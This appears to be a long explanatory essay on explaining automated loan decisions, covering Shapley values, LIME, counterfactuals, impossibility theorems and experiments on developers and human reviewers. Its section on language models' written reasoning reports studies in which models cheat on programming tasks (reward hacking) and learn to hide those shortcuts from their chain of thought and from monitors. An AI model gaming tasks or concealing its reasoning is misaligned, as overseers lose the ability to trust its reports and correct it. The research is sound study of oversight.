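*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses "black box" for both opaque and proprietary models. By that definition, even a short scorecard is a black box if the lender keeps it secret. An interpretable model lets people see the reasoning behind each prediction.

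Suppose the imagined lender's model uses only income and debt. It gives each applicant an approval chance, and the lender approves anyone at 50% or above. The whole model fits in a small table:

| Income | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Low (half of applicants) | 15% | 15% |
| Middle (a quarter) | 85% | 35% |
| High (a quarter) | 85% | 55% |

In every income group, half the applicants have low debt and half have high debt. The refused applicant has a middle income and high debt, so her approval chance is 35%. She can see from the table that the lender would have approved her with less debt or a higher income. A reviewer can ask why paying off debt doesn't improve the approval chance of people on low incomes.

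This explanation is perfectly faithful because the table is the model, but it doesn't show that the model is fair. Neither the applicant nor the reviewer can tell from it why the lender set the line between middle and high incomes where it did, or whether women fall just below that line more often than men.

The best-known case for interpretable models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. She wants developers to build interpretable models from the start, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where they might replace black boxes.

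*The Secrets of Machine Learning* takes the same position and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need black-box models. It suggests that developers use them anyway because machine learning developed around problems such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a single mistake does little harm, and because most developers do not try to build an interpretable model.

The argument depends on how much accuracy a lender would lose by using a simpler model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, say that complex models such as deep neural networks often achieve higher accuracy than simpler ones, but the studies Buijsman cites found no clear trade-off. The loss probably varies with the data, and a lender can measure it by building both kinds of model and comparing them. Rudin's position is strong at least against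 a lender that has never tried a simple model, because that lender cannot claim that it needs a complex one.

Even simple models become hard to read as they grow. A table covering 20 yes-or-no facts would need more than a million cells. Developers therefore use more compact forms, such as short decision trees or models that add up a separate score for each input. But a tree with hundreds of branches is not much easier to follow than a neural network.

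### Shapley values

If the lender will not publish its model, or uses one too complex to publish, it can tell the applicant how much each input contributed to her result. A widely used method called SHAP calculates these contributions using the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution for dividing a group's winnings among players who had contributed different amounts. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players.

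Imagine revealing the applicant's details one at a time and noting how much each one changes the model's average output. An input may have a larger effect if it comes early or late, so the method averages its effect over every possible order. For an input *j*, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *S* is a set of inputs revealed before *j*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among other applicants. The bracket is therefore the change in average output when *j* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*.

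The refused applicant's income and debt can be revealed in only two orders. Before either is revealed, the average approval chance is 40%. Revealing only her middle income raises it to 60%, the average of 85% and 35%. Revealing only her high debt lowers it to 30%. Revealing both gives 35%.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 40 to 60: +20 | 60 to 35: −25 |
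| Debt first | 30 to 35: +5 | 40 to 30: −10 |
| Average | **+12.5** | **−17.5** |

The two shares add up to −5 points, exactly the gap between her 35% and the average of 40%. This property is called completeness.

Income has a bigger effect when it comes first because the model combines the two inputs. A middle income helps a lot if debt is low and much less if debt is high. Shapley's rule divides the effect of the combination between income and debt. Shapley proved that only this rule meets a short list of conditions, including that players who contribute equally receive equal shares. These conditions are reasonable for dividing credit among inputs, but they have no bearing on whether the lender treats people fairly.

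The shares also depend on which applicants she is compared with. Suppose the lender compares her only with the people it approved, whose average chance is 75%. Filling in the missing details from that group gives 68.3% with only her income revealed and 48.3% with only her debt. Income's share is now −10 points and debt's is −30. Income's share has changed from positive to negative, although the model, the applicant and the formula are the same. Both answers are correct, because her income compares well with that of all applicants but poorly with that of approved applicants. A share therefore means little unless the lender states the comparison group.

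With 20 inputs there are about a million possible sets *S*, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is another popular attribution method. It creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula is usually linear, so each input raises or lowers the output at a constant rate, and LIME reports those rates.

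If LIME changed the applicant's file one band at a time, it would estimate that each step up in income adds 20 points to her approval chance and that moving from high to low debt adds 50. These numbers are not comparable with the Shapley values of +12.5 and −17.5, because the Shapley value for income reflects how her actual income compares with other people's, while LIME's figure estimates the effect of a small change in her income.

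LIME can mislead when a model's output doesn't follow a straight line. If people on middle incomes had the best chances and those earning more or less did worse, a line fitted to the three income levels could slope slightly down. A middle-income applicant might conclude that earning less would help, when any change in her income would hurt her chances.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. A lender can find one by running altered applications through the model, so it doesn't have to disclose how the model works. This makes counterfactuals attractive to companies with trade secrets, and the CJEU has suggested they might satisfy the duty to explain an automated credit decision.

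The method searches for the smallest change that would have led to approval. If *x* is the applicant's file, *x′* an altered file, *f* the model and *d* a measure of the distance between two files, it looks for

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \geq 50\%$$

Suppose the high income band starts $3,000 a year above what the applicant earns, and the low debt band starts $9,000 below what she owes. Either change would be enough for approval, since the higher income gives her a 55% chance and the lower debt gives her 85%. The income change is smaller in dollars, so the lender tells her, "If you had earned $3,000 more, we would have approved your loan."

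This is consistent with the Shapley values, in which income helped her and debt was the problem. Her income gave her a better chance than a typical applicant's income would have, and a higher income would have raised it further. But someone who read only the Shapley values would pay off debt and not try to raise her income. If the lender sends her only one explanation, she has no way of knowing that another valid method suggests a different change.

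Even the counterfactual depends on how the lender chooses to measure the size of a change. Many developers scale each change by how much that input varies between people. If incomes typically vary by $15,000 and debts by $60,000, the income change is 20% of the usual variation and the debt change is 15%, so the method would recommend paying off debt. Neither measure accounts for what the applicant can do. She may have no prospect of a raise but have savings she could use to pay off debt.

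A counterfactual also describes the model at one moment. To earn $3,000 more, she might have to change jobs, and a model that also uses time with an employer might then lower her score. The lender may have retrained its model before she reapplies. Unless the lender promises to honour the advice for a fixed period, she could follow it exactly and be refused again.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues investigated whether such conflicts arise in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the denial or against it.

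The interviewees counted it as a disagreement if the methods picked out different main factors, ranked them differently or gave the same factor opposite signs. They did not worry about differences in the raw numbers, since they knew that LIME and SHAP use different scales. The researchers turned these kinds of disagreement into six measures. "Feature agreement", for example, is the proportion of the top factors that two explanations share. If each lists five factors and three are on both lists, feature agreement is 0.6. "Rank agreement" is stricter and counts a shared factor only if it has the same position on both lists.

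They then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. These included the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, which has seven inputs, and data on 1,000 German loan applicants, which has 20. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, perhaps because there were more inputs to rank. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler type of model.

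Some pairs of methods agreed consistently. On photographs, LIME and SHAP gave very similar rankings, with a correlation of about 0.9, when the researchers grouped pixels into larger patches. But on news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position.

Finally, they showed about 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When SHAP was one of the conflicting methods, participants chose it about two-thirds of the time. The group was small and the examples were prepared, so the exact percentage matters less than the lack of an accepted way for trained people to decide.

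Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because their explanations may address different questions, as in the refused applicant's case. But if people treat them as answers to the same question, a lender can pick whichever explanation is easiest to defend.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models both to predict accurately and to make explanation methods agree more, and lets developers choose how much weight to give agreement. This could keep a lender from sending contradictory explanations. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, so an auditor should not treat agreement as evidence of faithfulness.

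### What the impossibility theorems prove

Better software might settle some of these disagreements, but it cannot remove every limit on attribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete, as Shapley values are, and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate score for each input, each input's share depends only on its own score. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method often used with neural networks.

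A second imaginary lender shows the problem. It has the same mix of applicants, but a different model:

| Income | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Low (half of applicants) | 30% | 30% |
| Middle (a quarter) | 85% | 35% |
| High (a quarter) | 55% | 25% |

This model lowers the approval chance of high earners who want to borrow, perhaps because a few of them defaulted in the past. The average approval chance is again 40%. It is 60% with only the applicant's income revealed, 30% with only her debt and 35% with both. Her Shapley values are therefore the same as before, +12.5 for income and −17.5 for debt. But a higher income would raise her chance to 55% at the first lender and lower it to 25% at this one.

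Suppose an adviser sees only the shares and has to say whether earning more would help. The shares are identical for both lenders, so whatever method the adviser uses, the chance of answering "yes" is the same for both. If that chance is 70%, the adviser is right 70% of the time about the first lender and 30% about the second. The two figures always add up to 100%, as they would if the adviser ignored the shares and tossed a coin, fair or weighted.

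Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs of models exist for any attribution value and any two kinds of behaviour a person might want to tell apart. In the language of statistical testing, their main result is

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

In this example, specificity is the guaranteed chance of answering "yes" when earning more would help, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of answering "no" when it would not. Guessing can reach the limit. A positive share therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing an input would raise the output, nor does a share of zero guarantee that the model ignores the input. Yet researchers in one study of clinical trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules made no difference to the measured effect on patients' survival.

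The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the input can vary over a range around the applicant's value and the comparison group includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to bend in different places, as any reasonably large neural network is. Attributions do show how a linear model behaves.

The result also concerns what a method can guarantee for every model of a given type. Real models might be better behaved than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues checked averages as well. For one very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution was wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the model was sensitive to the input at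 all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and two methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did better on tabular data, but not on images. These experiments covered only neural networks, so they are weaker evidence about a lender that uses decision trees.

Despite the theorem, anyone who can run the model can still answer the question by changing the applicant's income and seeing how the output changes. A single query of this kind would reveal what the second lender concealed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question and querying the model many times to answer it.

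Inputs are often correlated, as income and rent are, and developers can then train several equally accurate models, some relying more on income and others more on rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete all at once, where complete means that the ranking always places one of any two inputs above the other.

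The argument is only a few lines long, and a computer has checked it. If one model relies more on income and another more on rent, a faithful ranking must order these two features differently for each model. A stable ranking must keep the same order for both, so a ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the order of income and rent undecided.

A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore give two identical applicants different main reasons for refusal a month apart, even though the model's accuracy had not changed. Reporting income and rent as a tie would avoid this and be more honest, but it might not satisfy a rule requiring the lender to state the principal reason for a refusal.

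These theorems concern honest attempts to explain a model, but people can also arrange explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

### Language models' written reasoning

A lender might also use a large language model to read applications, recommend decisions and draft refusal letters. Many such models write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Training shapes this text too, and a model can write a convincing argument that had little to do with its answer. A chain of thought may therefore not explain the decision, even though it seems to give a reason in plain words, which attribution cannot do.

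In 2025, OpenAI researchers measured how useful a model's written reasoning was for detecting reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. *CoT Monitoring* reports that an older model, GPT-4o, was very effective at catching a more advanced model cheating on programming tasks when it could read that model's reasoning, but much less effective when it could see only the actions and outputs. The advanced model often wrote openly that it planned to get around the task. The researchers left open whether the reasoning was fully faithful, since it could reveal a lot and still omit something important.

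Later experiments showed that training can lead a model to write reasoning that doesn't match what it does. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models on tasks that allowed cheating. When they added a common penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour, the models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

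Google found a similar effect when it analysed an existing small training run, not part of any released model, to estimate what happens if training acts directly on a model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared, fell by 61%, so anyone reading the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating less.

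Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the beginning. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

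One small run cannot show how often this happens elsewhere, but the mechanism would matter to the lender. Suppose its staff marked down any draft that mentioned an applicant's neighbourhood. The model might learn to stop using the neighbourhood in its decisions, or only to stop mentioning it, and the lender could not tell which from the refusal letters.

Monitors catch misbehaving AI systems partly by reading the systems' written reasoning. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let monitors catch such systems are weakening.

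### What an auditor or an appellant can infer

An auditor with an interpretable model can work out the result for anyone, including people who never applied, and can prove that the model uses a particular input. To find out whether the model disadvantages women, the auditor still needs data on real applicants, because a rule that never mentions sex can affect women and men differently. An applicant who appeals and can read the model can check whether the lender applied its own rule correctly, but she needs a different argument, and probably a different forum, to show that the rule itself is unjust.

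Shapley values and LIME are most useful for deciding what to investigate. If debt has a large negative share and the appellant has already paid off the debt, she should ask to see the debt figure in her file. An auditor can also treat a large share as a lead, but a small share for sex, or for a close substitute such as a name, does not rule out discrimination. The auditor would have to change that detail in many applications, keep everything else the same, and check whether the results changed.

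A counterfactual gives an applicant appealing a loan refusal a precise claim to check. If the lender says that $3,000 more income would have been enough, and she can prove that it left out a $4,000 bonus, her appeal should succeed. She cannot infer that income was the main reason for the refusal, or that more income was the only way to get approval. An auditor also cannot judge a model from the counterfactuals the lender chooses to send, because each may be true while the lender withholds embarrassing ones.

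A language model's written reasoning is better evidence when it reveals a problem than when it does not. If the model writes that it marked an applicant down for her neighbourhood, an auditor should investigate, though the explanation might be wrong. If it mentions only her debt, her neighbourhood may still have affected the recommendation. The auditor can resubmit the application, once with a different address and once with the debt paid off, and compare the recommendations. Because the model's answers may vary between runs, the auditor would need to repeat each version several times.

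Most of these checks require access to the model, which an auditor may have but an appellant almost never does. A lender could give an appellant some of the benefit of these checks by letting her name a few changes to her application and having staff run the model on each. The applicant in this example would need only two tests, one with a higher income and the same debt, and one with the same income and less debt. She would then know that either change would have got her the loan, and could choose the one she could manage.

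## Experiments on developers, decision-makers and people affected

Codes, impact assessments and explanations protect a refused loan applicant only if they change what somebody does. The lender's engineers have to build the model differently, its credit officers have to catch more of the model's mistakes, or the applicant has to make a better appeal. Researchers can test for such changes by giving a safeguard to some people, chosen at random, but not others. A large difference between the groups is then probably due to the safeguard rather than to the kind of person who likes using it.

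### Showing developers a code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics to guide decisions in computing. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether it does in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer.

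The researchers told about half of the participants that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, most adapted from dilemmas programmers had posted online, and chose one of two actions or "unsure".

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

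The researchers detected no effect, but this does not show that there is none. With groups of 49 and 56, a standard test is likely to detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. If the code had cut the share willing to cheat from 40% to 25%, a valuable effect, the study would probably have missed it. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results.

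Some scenarios also left little room for improvement. In one, a developer could either copy the company's source code to a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Nearly all the students chose to stay late, with or without the ACM code. The comparison group had also just read that their new employer had strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore compared a detailed code with a general reminder, which might have some effect of its own.

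The participants were only saying what they would do, and nobody could discipline them for it. A code might have effects inside a company that a questionnaire cannot reproduce, since an engineer could cite it when refusing an order, or a manager could use it to justify dismissing someone. Hagendorff cites the experiment as evidence that ethical principles have no significant influence on developers' decisions, but it shows only that reading a code once, with nothing at stake, did not greatly change what people said they would do.

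A later experiment supports that conclusion. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 225 computing students and professionals to see a multimedia version of the same code or not. Both groups then answered questions about ethical dilemmas and their own morality, and their answers did not differ measurably. Kluge Corrêa and colleagues call their intervention passive and suggest testing more active ones. McNamara and colleagues report that several similar experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect.

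McNamara and colleagues did find a difference linked to knowing about a real scandal. When asked whether they recognised any news stories, nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. The other students were significantly more likely to agree. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so the knowledge may not have caused the difference. But the result suggests that a concrete story could influence people more than a list of principles.

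### Stories, datasheets and toolkits

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for "responsible AI"), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested stories on people who build AI systems, most of whom had no special interest in ethics. They advertised the research as a study of model evaluation in general, because a study of ethics would have attracted people who already cared about it.

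Each of the 29 participants listed the harms that one of their own projects might cause. They did this for two of the fairness goals in Microsoft's impact assessment guide, one about allocating resources and the other about stereotyping and demeaning people. Everyone did the first task without help. For the second, a language model wrote each participant two stories about harms their system might cause. Some participants got plain stories, and others got stories designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one example, a company's maintenance system delays repairs to the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the disabled employee who depends on it eventually gets trapped.

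People who read the vivid stories spent an average of 16.6 minutes on the second task, up from 5.4 on the first, and listed 2.3 harms, up from 1.3. People who read the plain stories spent 8.3 minutes, up from 7.5, and listed slightly fewer harms than before. The vivid stories also led people to think of more kinds of harm they had not already listed, 1.4 on average compared with 0.3.

The comparison between vivid and plain stories is fair, because everyone read their stories during the second task. The comparison with having no story is weaker, because people may have improved or tired by the second task. The study also counted only the harms people wrote down and did not measure whether they changed any products. A dramatic story might lead a team to worry about an unlikely disaster and overlook a common problem, such as women's short credit histories.

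*Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, by Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), comes closer to measuring what developers build. Twelve data scientists, each with at least five years' experience, built one model to predict the risk of bank loans and another to predict people's incomes. They built their first model without any prompt about fairness. For the second, six read a short text about bias against women in lending, and six used Aequitas, a free toolkit that measures a model's bias and displays the results.

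The researchers looked for 12 responsible practices, such as examining subgroups in the data and comparing several models. People who read the text went from an average of 2.8 practices to 5.7, and people with the toolkit went from 3.7 to about 8. None of the 12 participants had checked their first model for bias. Four of the six who read the text and all six with the toolkit checked their second model.

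Dong and colleagues measured how often each model's positive predictions were wrong for the disadvantaged group, relative to the other group. A ratio of 1 would mean the errors were equally common. The average ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.18 with the toolkit, a large and statistically significant improvement, and from 2.05 to 1.65 with the text alone, which could have been due to chance. The text seems to have made people try harder, but the toolkit, which demanded more mental effort, also showed them where the problem was.

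These averages are imprecise because each group had only six people. The count of practices also slightly favours the toolkit, because anyone who uses it to measure bias automatically completes one of the 12. Average accuracy fell from 61% to 58% in the toolkit group, but the study was too small to show whether the drop was more than chance. This would matter to a lender's manager, because even a small loss of accuracy could mean more defaults.

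Documentation can also help people notice problems. For a doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while they examined photographs for a face recognition system. In the scenario, a jewellery chain wanted the system to identify repeat offenders and "suspicious behaviour". Boyd had chosen the photographs so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white, which could make the system less accurate for women and for people who did not appear white. Some engineers also received a datasheet describing the data, like those that internal auditors collect under the SMACTR procedure. The engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one.

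Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were prominent in the news. The engineers might have noticed less at another time. Thinking aloud to a researcher may also make people more careful than they would be alone.

People may put much less effort into a form once it becomes routine. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) analysed a checklist that authors completed at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference, and found that 53% of them dismissed the potential risks or social effects of their work. When authors had to justify answering "no" to a question, 44.9% of the justifications were very short or blank. The analysis was not an experiment, and some of the research may have posed little risk, though a reviewer cannot tell this from a blank justification.

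### Better data or better intentions

The largest experiment on developers compared such prompts with a change to the training data. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers write programs to predict people's mathematics test scores from details on a job application. Most of the engineers did the task as graded homework for a university machine learning course, and the rest were freelancers. The programs made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

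The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One group received training data that left out some kinds of people, as real data often does, and another received data without this fault. The other two groups received the faulty data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of them also received a plain-language guide to correcting the fault.

Better data did the most to reduce bias. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to financial incentives when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by reducing scattered errors rather than errors that consistently went against particular groups. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and overall the engineers given the guide wrote worse programs than those given only the reminder.

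This is stronger evidence than a written scenario can provide, because the researchers compared working programs with real results. It also matters to the imagined lender. Its repayment records leave out everyone it refused, and reminding its engineers about fairness would not supply the missing data.

Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or people who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. But men's programs tended to make similar mistakes to one another, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled out more errors than averaging two men's. For this task, at least, diverse hiring would have reduced bias only if managers combined people's work.

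### Relying too much or too little

Ethical arguments can affect whether managers choose to use an AI model. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) showed business decision-makers randomly assigned arguments about AI and fairness. Those who read that algorithmic bias was inescapable tended to abandon AI for human review, even when the AI reduced gender and racial differences. Arguments that compared the AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. An ethics warning that doesn't mention how people were deciding before can therefore lead a company to choose the more discriminatory process.

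Loan officers can misuse a model's advice by accepting it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). Human oversight improves decisions only if officers can tell right advice from wrong. Buijsman reviews a series of experiments in which people mostly could not do this.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, saw the answer of an AI system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their minds. Although the researchers paid them for each correct judgment, they were right 55.5% of the time before they saw the system's answers and 53.9% afterwards. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

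Buijsman attributes the result to this stubbornness, but that does not seem to explain all of it. The system's accuracy was 30.5 points higher than the participants'. If it had kept that lead on the reviews they saw, and they had changed their answers in a random 28% of disagreements, their accuracy should have risen by about 8.5 points. They may have changed their minds in the wrong cases, or the reviews they saw may have been unusually hard for the system.

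Telling people how accurate a system is has only a modest effect on how often they agree with it. Buijsman reports an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019) in which people agreed with a system 81% of the time when they believed it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when they believed it was 60% accurate. They adjusted somewhat more after seeing how well it performed. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found that people in a game involving risky financial choices followed advice merely because it came from an AI, even when it contradicted their own assessment and the information in front of them. This sometimes harmed others.

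Most of these participants were ordinary people doing unfamiliar tasks, but Dell'Acqua (2022) tested 181 professional recruiters, who each evaluated 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. According to Buijsman, recruiters using a system that was 85% accurate did worse overall than those using one that was 75% accurate. With the more accurate system, they spent less time on each candidate and clicked on less information. Experienced recruiters did better than others with the less accurate system, because they were more likely to think for themselves, but worse with the more accurate one.

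Training does not necessarily help either. In 2023, researchers gave business problems to 758 consultants, some of whom could use the language model GPT-4. The problems required contextual information that the model lacked, and consultants who used it gave answers 23% worse than those who worked alone. Answers were 29% worse among users who had received brief training in using the model and 16% worse among those who had not. Buijsman suspects that the trained consultants copied its answers more readily. Today's models would handle many of those problems better, but the recruiters' experience suggests that people check less as a system improves.

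These comparisons show that a person's final approval is a weak safeguard. Because none of them varied whether people received an explanation, they don't show that explanations would make it stronger.

### Adding an explanation

When researchers do vary the explanation, the standard methods make little difference, according to the studies Buijsman cites. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI generally did better than people without it, but on average worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Here too, whether the system explained itself had no significant effect. But the experiments used many kinds of explanation, so an average effect of about zero could hide some that work.

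Successful explanations seem to make the AI's answer easier to check. Buijsman cites two studies, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), in which researchers designed explanations to do this for a particular task. People relied less on wrong answers and did better overall.

For the lender, this would favour an explanation that directs the credit officer to a document. The officer has nothing to verify if the explanation is "Debt: −17.5 points", but can look up the loan in a minute if it is "The model counted a $9,000 loan that the applicant says she has repaid". This only works for errors of fact. If the model gives too much weight to people's college or neighbourhood, there may be no document that reveals the mistake.

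Explanations can also protect people when a system gets worse. Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that provided answers either with or without explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and they did better while it was accurate. When it started making more mistakes, they kept relying on it just as much, and the people who had depended on it most did worst. A lender that measured its officers' performance only in the first few months might therefore conclude that explanations don't help.

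Even a persuasive explanation may not help people recognise a wrong answer. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to judge someone's occupation from a short biography, and showed them an AI's recommendation and the words that had influenced it. People overrode recommendations that matched gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were associated with gender but irrelevant to the job, and accepted mistaken recommendations that matched them when the words looked relevant. The explanations did not help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones in either case.

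This is a serious problem for the lender because, as Robbins pointed out, a model can discriminate through combinations of details that look harmless. An officer who saw "length of credit history" at the top of the list would have no reason to object, even if the model used it in a way that disadvantaged women.

### Feeling fairly treated

Applicants may care how a lender treats them as well as what it decides. Buijsman cites the philosophers Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who argue that procedural justice includes a chance to be heard, even when this is not needed to reach the right result, and that it matters whether people feel fairly treated. Several experiments have measured whether procedural safeguards make people feel this way.

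Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed people automated decisions, such as a refused loan, with different styles of explanation. For example, one style listed how much each input had counted, and another described a similar past case. The style affected judgments of fairness mainly when the same person could compare several. When each person saw only one, the researchers found no clear difference. Real applicants usually receive a single letter, so a lender that redesigns its explanations might see little change in how fair people think it is.

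Having some control over the result may matter more than having it explained. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Lee, Jain and colleagues had small groups use an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining the algorithm's standard of fairness did not make the division seem fairer. Explaining how the algorithm had produced the result made some people think the division fairer and others less fair, perhaps because they could now see who had done better. Letting the group adjust the division made it seem fairer across the board.

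*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Yurrita and colleagues (2023), is the closest of these studies to the imagined lender's situation. It tested explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision, separately and together, on 267 people in a loan approval scenario. Explanations made people think the lender had informed them more fairly, and the right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. People may reasonably doubt that an employee who approves a computer's output will do much for them, even though companies often present a "human in the loop" as reassurance.

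These results support the claim that applicants value the chance to appeal, but they do not show that appeals correct wrong decisions. In a loan scenario, people judge the offer of an appeal without learning whether anyone would consider it. A lender could win the same approval with a process that rejects every appeal. It could also make applicants feel better informed with a clear but false explanation, as Metikoš and van Domselaar feared courts might do.

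The people who divided goods as a group could at least change the result, but they knew what they wanted and could see everyone's share, whereas a refused applicant sees only her own case. To test whether explanations help such applicants, researchers would have to plant errors in some applicants' files, give only some of those applicants an explanation, and count how many found the error and got the decision reversed. They would also need to include correctly refused applicants, because otherwise an explanation that simply encouraged everyone to appeal would look like a success.

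### From the laboratory to the lender

These experiments probably make safeguards look better than they are, because workplace conditions are difficult to reproduce in an hour. Nahar's participants saw their stories once, during a session with a researcher, but an employee who reads a similar story with every quarterly assessment may soon skim it. Dong's data scientists were free to choose a fairer model, whereas an engineer at the lender might need a manager to accept lower accuracy shortly before a launch.

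Other features of the experiments probably make safeguards look less effective than they would be in practice. Someone paid a small amount to judge hotel reviews has no expertise to combine with the system's advice and will not have to defend the decision to a customer. The experiments with the ACM code left out everything that might have given it force, such as managers who follow it and penalties for breaking it. A lender cannot assume that its own results would be better or worse than the laboratory's.

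The results are more useful for choosing between safeguards than for predicting how well one will work. A lender with a limited budget has better reason to improve its training data and give engineers a tool for measuring bias than to circulate its code of conduct again. It also has good reason to doubt that a loan officer who sees the model's score before judging an application will catch the model's mistakes, whatever explanation comes with the score. It should not take applicants' satisfaction with its appeals process as evidence that the process works.

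The lender could learn more by running its own experiments. It could insert test files with known errors into its officers' ordinary work, show the model's explanation for a random half of them, and compare how many errors the officers caught with and without the explanation. The officers would have to know that such tests took place, though not which files were tests, and the lender would have to keep the test files from affecting real customers.

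The lender could also approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse, and see how many repaid. Some would default, which would cost the lender money and could leave those borrowers worse off, so it would need to keep the loans small. But it would have some evidence about the people it normally turns away, which neither its engineers nor its appeals staff could get from past loans.

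## Interviews and observation inside companies

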